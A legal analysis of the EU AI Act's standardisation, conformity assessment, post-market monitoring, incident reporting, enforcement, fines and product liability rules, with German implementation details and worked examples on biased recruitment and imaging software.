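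The missing standards also affect which assessment procedure providers of biometric systems can use. Unless standards or common specifications arrive before the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, all of these providers will need a notified body. But a provider of recruitment systems may assess its own system whether or not a standard exists. Under product law, makers of some toys and machines may not assess their own products without a suitable standard. The AI Act is therefore more lenient than ordinary product law in a situation where the provider has little to measure its system against.

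### Who checks the standard

Lawyers disagree about what the Commission must check before it lists a standard. Article 10(6) of the EU's Standardisation Regulation requires the Commission to publish the standard's reference if the standard "satisfies the requirements" that it aims to cover. In *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, Tretow (2026) asks whether this means the Commission must check the standard's content or mainly its form.

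Suppose a future standard on training data lets each provider choose its own measure of bias. A reviewer who checked only the standard's form would confirm that it contains the chapter on bias the Commission had asked for. Checking its content would mean determining whether a provider could follow that chapter and still use data that violate Article 10.

Dingemann and Kottmann defended the narrower view in a 2020 legal opinion for Germany's economics ministry. They thought the Commission should mainly check that the standard matches its request and is complete and consistent. They argued that the NLF rests on the legislature's decision to leave detail to experts, and that the Commission lacks the staff to repeat the experts' work. They also pointed out that Article 10(6) doesn't involve the committee of member states, which suggested to them that the legislature did not intend a full review.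 In their view, the Commission can look more closely if there are concrete signs of a defect, but it must involve that committee.

Tretow replies that the wording refers to the law's requirements and not just to the Commission's request. He argues that member states don't need a seat in the ordinary procedure because they can object to a standard before or after its listing. His main reason is democratic, since private organisations that fill in abstract legal requirements act almost as legislators, and the Commission's review serves as a check on them. The Commission may rely on the experts for technical detail, but it has to look more closely where a standard involves a value judgement. It must also check that the standards bodies followed the essential rules of procedure.

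Tretow has the better argument on the wording, and he reports that the Commission has moved to reviewing content. In daily work the two positions are closer than they look, because both require a deeper check once there are signs of a defect. The difference matters mostly in court. If listing a standard means that the Commission vouches for its content, the EU Court of Justice can review that content and annul the listing. Tretow doesn't expect the Court to be strict, since the legislature kept Articles 8 to 15 abstract to give the standards bodies room.

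Klindt also rejects the idea that AI standards are political while older ones were purely technical. A very strict standard for building products puts health ahead of companies' economic freedom, which is also a value judgement. This usefully corrects the view that the AI Act has corrupted a neutral system. But the value judgements in an AI standard can concern who gets a job or a loan, and standards committees have much less experience with those.

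### Can product safety protect fundamental rights?

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights. They argue that combining the two can fail if it ignores their structural differences. In another version of the article, they warn that the Act may provide too little of both product safety and fundamental rights protection. They point to three familiar difficulties in regulating technology: law falls behind technical change, the legal means may not suit the ends, and institutions tend to keep to their old ways.

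Kaminski and Selbst trace the mismatch to how the Act defines high-risk AI. They argue that the Act treats AI systems as products like lifts or toys, when many are closer to bureaucratic procedures for making decisions. Product safety law allows some remaining risk and relies on recalls if the harm is too great. Under fundamental rights law, the question is normally whether someone's rights were violated, not whether the harm was tolerable.

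The assessment routes partly support this criticism. An outside examiner assesses the imaging software, but the provider assesses the recruitment software itself, even though that software could shut thousands of people out of work. According to Recital 125, the legislature limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience lies in product safety and the risks here are different. That is a sensible reason not to give certifiers a task they can't yet perform, but it doesn't make the provider's own judgement any more reliable.

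According to a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the obligations that "bite hardest" are the ones an auditor can check. An auditor can easily establish that a risk management plan exists, but it is much harder to tell whether the plan would have stopped an unfair rejection.

Defenders of the product safety model can reply that it is familiar, testable and already staffed. Manufacturers know the procedure, and the imaging company can add AI to a file it already keeps. A new AI licensing system would have taken years to build. The Act is also not the only protection for fundamental rights, as Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge, because data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score credit, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

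Critics sometimes underrate the claim that the requirements are testable. Suppose recruitment software shortlists 20 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of equally qualified women in a test. Anyone with suitable data can measure that difference, and a provider required to run the test may find a fault it would otherwise miss. But the test doesn't show whether the difference is lawful. EU discrimination law has no general percentage below which unequal treatment becomes acceptable, and an employer can sometimes justify a rule that disadvantages one group. A standards committee that set a limit of, say, three percentage points would be making a legal choice, the kind Tretow wants the Commission to examine closely.

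*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are also less mature than those for health and safety. It proposes that regulators learn quickly and systematically from early cases, which seems more realistic than waiting for a complete set of measures.

The claim about staff is the weakest of the three. Europe has accreditation bodies, notified bodies and inspectors, and Jacobs and colleagues found that the competence rules for notified bodies in the sector laws largely suit AI. However, both the national authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, according to recital 2 of the European Union's 2026 amendment. An experienced examiner of pressure vessels would also need new training to judge a recruitment model.

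Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

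## After the sale: monitoring, incident reports, recalls and liability

No outsider examines recruitment software or most other Annex III systems before sale, so any independent check has to come afterwards. The AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring their own systems and allows market surveillance authorities to intervene.

### Monitoring and correction by the provider

The technical file must contain a monitoring plan. Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, rather than just wait for complaints, and check whether the system still meets the legal requirements. Every few months, a provider of recruitment software might compare how often its system shortlists men and women at each customer.

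The deployer holds much of that data. An employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, while the software company may see only the scores. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider, but it doesn't settle the details, so the sales contract will probably determine how much the provider learns.

If the provider has reason to think that the system doesn't comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell distributors and deployers, even if no one has been harmed. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

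### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. The deadlines in the 2024 text depend on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days after the provider or deployer learns of it |
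| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete.

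The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Software companies usually want to fix a bad fault right away, so they should save the faulty version and its logs before installing the fix.

The Medical Devices Regulation uses the same periods of 2, 10 and 15 days, though its 2-day limit concerns serious threats to public health. To avoid double reporting, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights law. If imaging software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law alone. If the software works worse for women and this amounts to unlawful discrimination, the manufacturer must report that under the AI Act as well.

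Deployers also have reporting duties. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must make the provider's report itself. If it has reason to think a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and notify the provider or distributor and the authority.

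Unlike a hospital whose patient has died, an employer may not know that its software has broken discrimination law, because the pattern shows only across many applicants. Such breaches will therefore probably occur far more often than they are reported.

### An enforcement case

Suppose several women complain to the Bundesnetzagentur in 2028 that recruitment software keeps rejecting them. The agency regulates telecommunications, energy, post, railways and now AI in Germany. Under Article 79, it must evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

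Most of the agency's investigative powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems. The agency can demand documents, enter business premises, buy a sample under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, also allows it to inspect and sample systems remotely, including through programming interfaces. The KI-MIG is part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). For the recruitment software, the agency could open a test account and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

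Article 74 adds powers designed for AI. The provider must give the agency full access to its training, validation and test data. It must also hand over the source code, but only if the agency needs it to assess compliance and other tests have not settled the matter.

If the agency finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Retraining and retesting a model can easily take longer, so the provider may have to switch the system off in the meantime. The provider must apply the correction throughout the EU, not just in Germany.

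If the provider does too little, the agency can provisionally ban the system or order its withdrawal or recall. The agency must then inform the Commission and the other member states. German authorities send these notices through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which is a more natural channel for notices about dangerous machines than for notices about biased recruitment software.

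The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other states must follow it. If a state objects or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the agency and the provider and must decide within six months of the original notice. If it upholds the measure, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, Germany must lift the measure.

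The provider may gain time by challenging an administrative order in Germany, because an objection or lawsuit normally suspends the order unless the authority has ordered immediate enforcement. The KI-MIG removes this suspension for orders by the financial regulator and for certain orders on radio equipment and medical devices, but not for orders on recruitment software.

These provisions closely follow the model provisions in Decision 768/2008, as does Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, a waterworks control system might meet every requirement but react badly to a rare combination of sensor failures. The authority can order the provider to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the order. Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing CE mark. For products under Section A of Annex I, authorities use the sector's own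 procedure if it offers equivalent protection.

### What recalling software means

Medienanstalt RLP (2025), a German media regulator, reproduces the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get a system that deployers already have returned to the provider, taken out of service or switched off.

The last option makes some software much easier to recall than physical goods. A toaster manufacturer has to persuade thousands of owners to send their toasters back, and many never will. The provider of an online recruitment service can switch it off for every customer within minutes. Software on customers' own computers is harder to recall, because the provider needs a working update channel or has to ask each deployer to remove the software.

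Suddenly switching off a system can also do harm. A hospital that relies on imaging software needs another way to read its scans, and may be safer with an earlier version without the fault. A recall comes too late for applicants whom biased software has already rejected, and the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to reopen those decisions.

In Klindt's view, a manufacturer's duty under civil law normally ends with a clear warning. Under public law, an authority may order a recall even where a civil court would not. For software, cost is also a weaker reason to stop at a warning, because sending every user a fix may cost little more than sending the warning.

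### Consumer products outside the high-risk class

Many consumer products contain AI that isn't high-risk. *Recital 166* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls the General Product Safety Regulation (EU) 2023/988, or GPSR, a "safety net" for them. The GPSR has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers consumer products unless more specific EU law with the same protective aim takes precedence, according to *Das neue Produktsicherheitsgesetz* by the law firm Hengeler Mueller.

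Suppose an AI coach in a home exercise machine raises the resistance too fast for a user with a weak heart, and no special law covers that risk. The manufacturer should have considered the risk before sale, because the GPSR's internal risk analysis must consider learning and predictive functions, as Lenz and Bertram (2025) point out in *Neue Spielregeln im EU-Produktrecht*. After an accident, the manufacturer must notify the authority without delay. If it recalls the machine, it must offer the user a prompt, free remedy, such as a repair, a replacement or a refund, which is a right the AI Act does not give buyers.

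The GPSR has gaps as a safety net. It protects the health and safety of consumers, so it doesn't help a job applicant who suffers discrimination. It also defines a product as an "item", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers apps sold without a device. Klindt's rule that software alone is not a product may still have some relevance to such apps. Germany has since amended its Product Safety Act through the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes und weiterer produktsicherheitsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), so the 2021 edition of Klindt's commentary on the Act predates the current text.

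### Supervision in Germany

The KI-MIG entered into force on 29 July 2026, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that day. It makes the agency the market surveillance authority for AI wherever the law names no other body, and the central office for complaints. Several other authorities keep or gain a share of the work:

- Existing product authorities supervise AI in products under Section A of Annex I, so a manufacturer of medical devices deals with the authority it already knows.
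- BaFin, the financial regulator, is responsible for AI directly connected with the regulated business of the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises.
- An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises high-risk AI for policing, migration, courts and democratic processes.
- The federal states supervise AI that their own public bodies use, and AI in journalism and advertising by media companies.

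The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, so it shares the agency's leadership. Its independence therefore depends on a ban on outside instructions and on staff who answer only to the chamber while they work for it.

A new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the authorities and offers them technical expertise on request. It also supports the authorities responsible for machinery, even though machinery is now in Section B, so inspectors who know presses and robots can get help with neural networks.

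The industry association Bitkom warned in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* that involving 16 states could create a patchwork, for example where state bodies use AI. The states may delegate their powers to the Bundesnetzagentur. In July 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of testing companies, welcomed an understanding between the federal government and the states to pool supervision at the agency. According to its *KI-MIG*, the federal government and the states still had to conclude the formal agreement, and the agency still needed enough staff and equipment.

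Since 2 August 2026 the authorities have been able to check compliance and penalise breaches, as Bitkom notes in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026). Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, enforcement mainly covers banned practices and transparency duties.

### Fines

Article 99 sets three upper limits:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
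|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and other companies | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million | 1% |

The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for selling high-risk software that breaks the rules. For a small provider with a turnover of €10 million, the limit would be €300,000.

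Noerr summarised the fines in 2024 as up to 7 per cent of turnover for companies and "up to €35 million for individuals". This is misleading because the €35 million also applies to companies, as an alternative to the percentage, and because both figures apply only to prohibited practices. A client with a faulty high-risk system faces the second tier of fines.

Neither Article 99 nor the German list of additional fines includes a specific fine for failing to report an incident. The German list covers other breaches, such as failing to explain an AI-assisted decision to the person affected, with fines of up to €50,000. An authority could probably still penalise the provider under Article 17, which requires a reporting procedure, but it would have to show that the procedure was deficient, not just that a report never arrived. Public bodies in Germany pay no fines under the Act.

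### Liability for harm

The AI Act gives injured people no claim for compensation. It leaves existing rights to damages untouched, according to recital 9 in the German text of the *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2024). The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will change those rights for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), brought that cut-off forward by a day.

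In February 2026, Germany's government presented its implementing bill as the first comprehensive reform of product liability law since 1989 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundestag passed it in the week of 9 October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules apply in Germany from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

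The directive ends an old dispute by treating software as a product however the customer receives it, whether on a disc or as a download. The provider of an AI system will usually count as its manufacturer and be liable even without fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) concludes that courts will use the AI Act as a benchmark.

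If imaging software sold in 2029 misses a tumour and the patient sues, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include its training data. If the patient shows that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Training the software on unrepresentative scans, in breach of Article 10 of the AI Act, might be enough. The patient generally still has to prove that the defect caused her injury. But if this is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the software is complex, the court can presume the causal link once she has shown that it is likely.

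Freshfields doubts that breaches of process duties, such as risk management or monitoring after the sale, make a product defective. That seems right in principle, since a company can neglect its paperwork and still sell safe software. But the firm also gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption, which is hard to reconcile with that doubt. It also treats human oversight as a process duty, although Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that a person can oversee it, which is a property of the product. Courts will have to decide which duties concern the process and which concern the product.

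Safety rules still matter for liability after machinery moves to Section B. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, also from Freshfields, point out that a breach of the Machinery Regulation's safety rules can count against the manufacturer in the same way.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for longer than before. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still update its software remains in control of it, and a missing security update can itself be a defect. This makes Klindt's view that a warning is normally enough harder to defend, at least for products that the manufacturer can repair remotely. Easier access to evidence may also make damages claims more common than they have been in his experience.

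The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A woman rejected by biased recruitment software therefore can't claim compensation from its manufacturer under product liability law, even if the software clearly breaches the AI Act. She has to bring a claim under discrimination law, usually against the employer.
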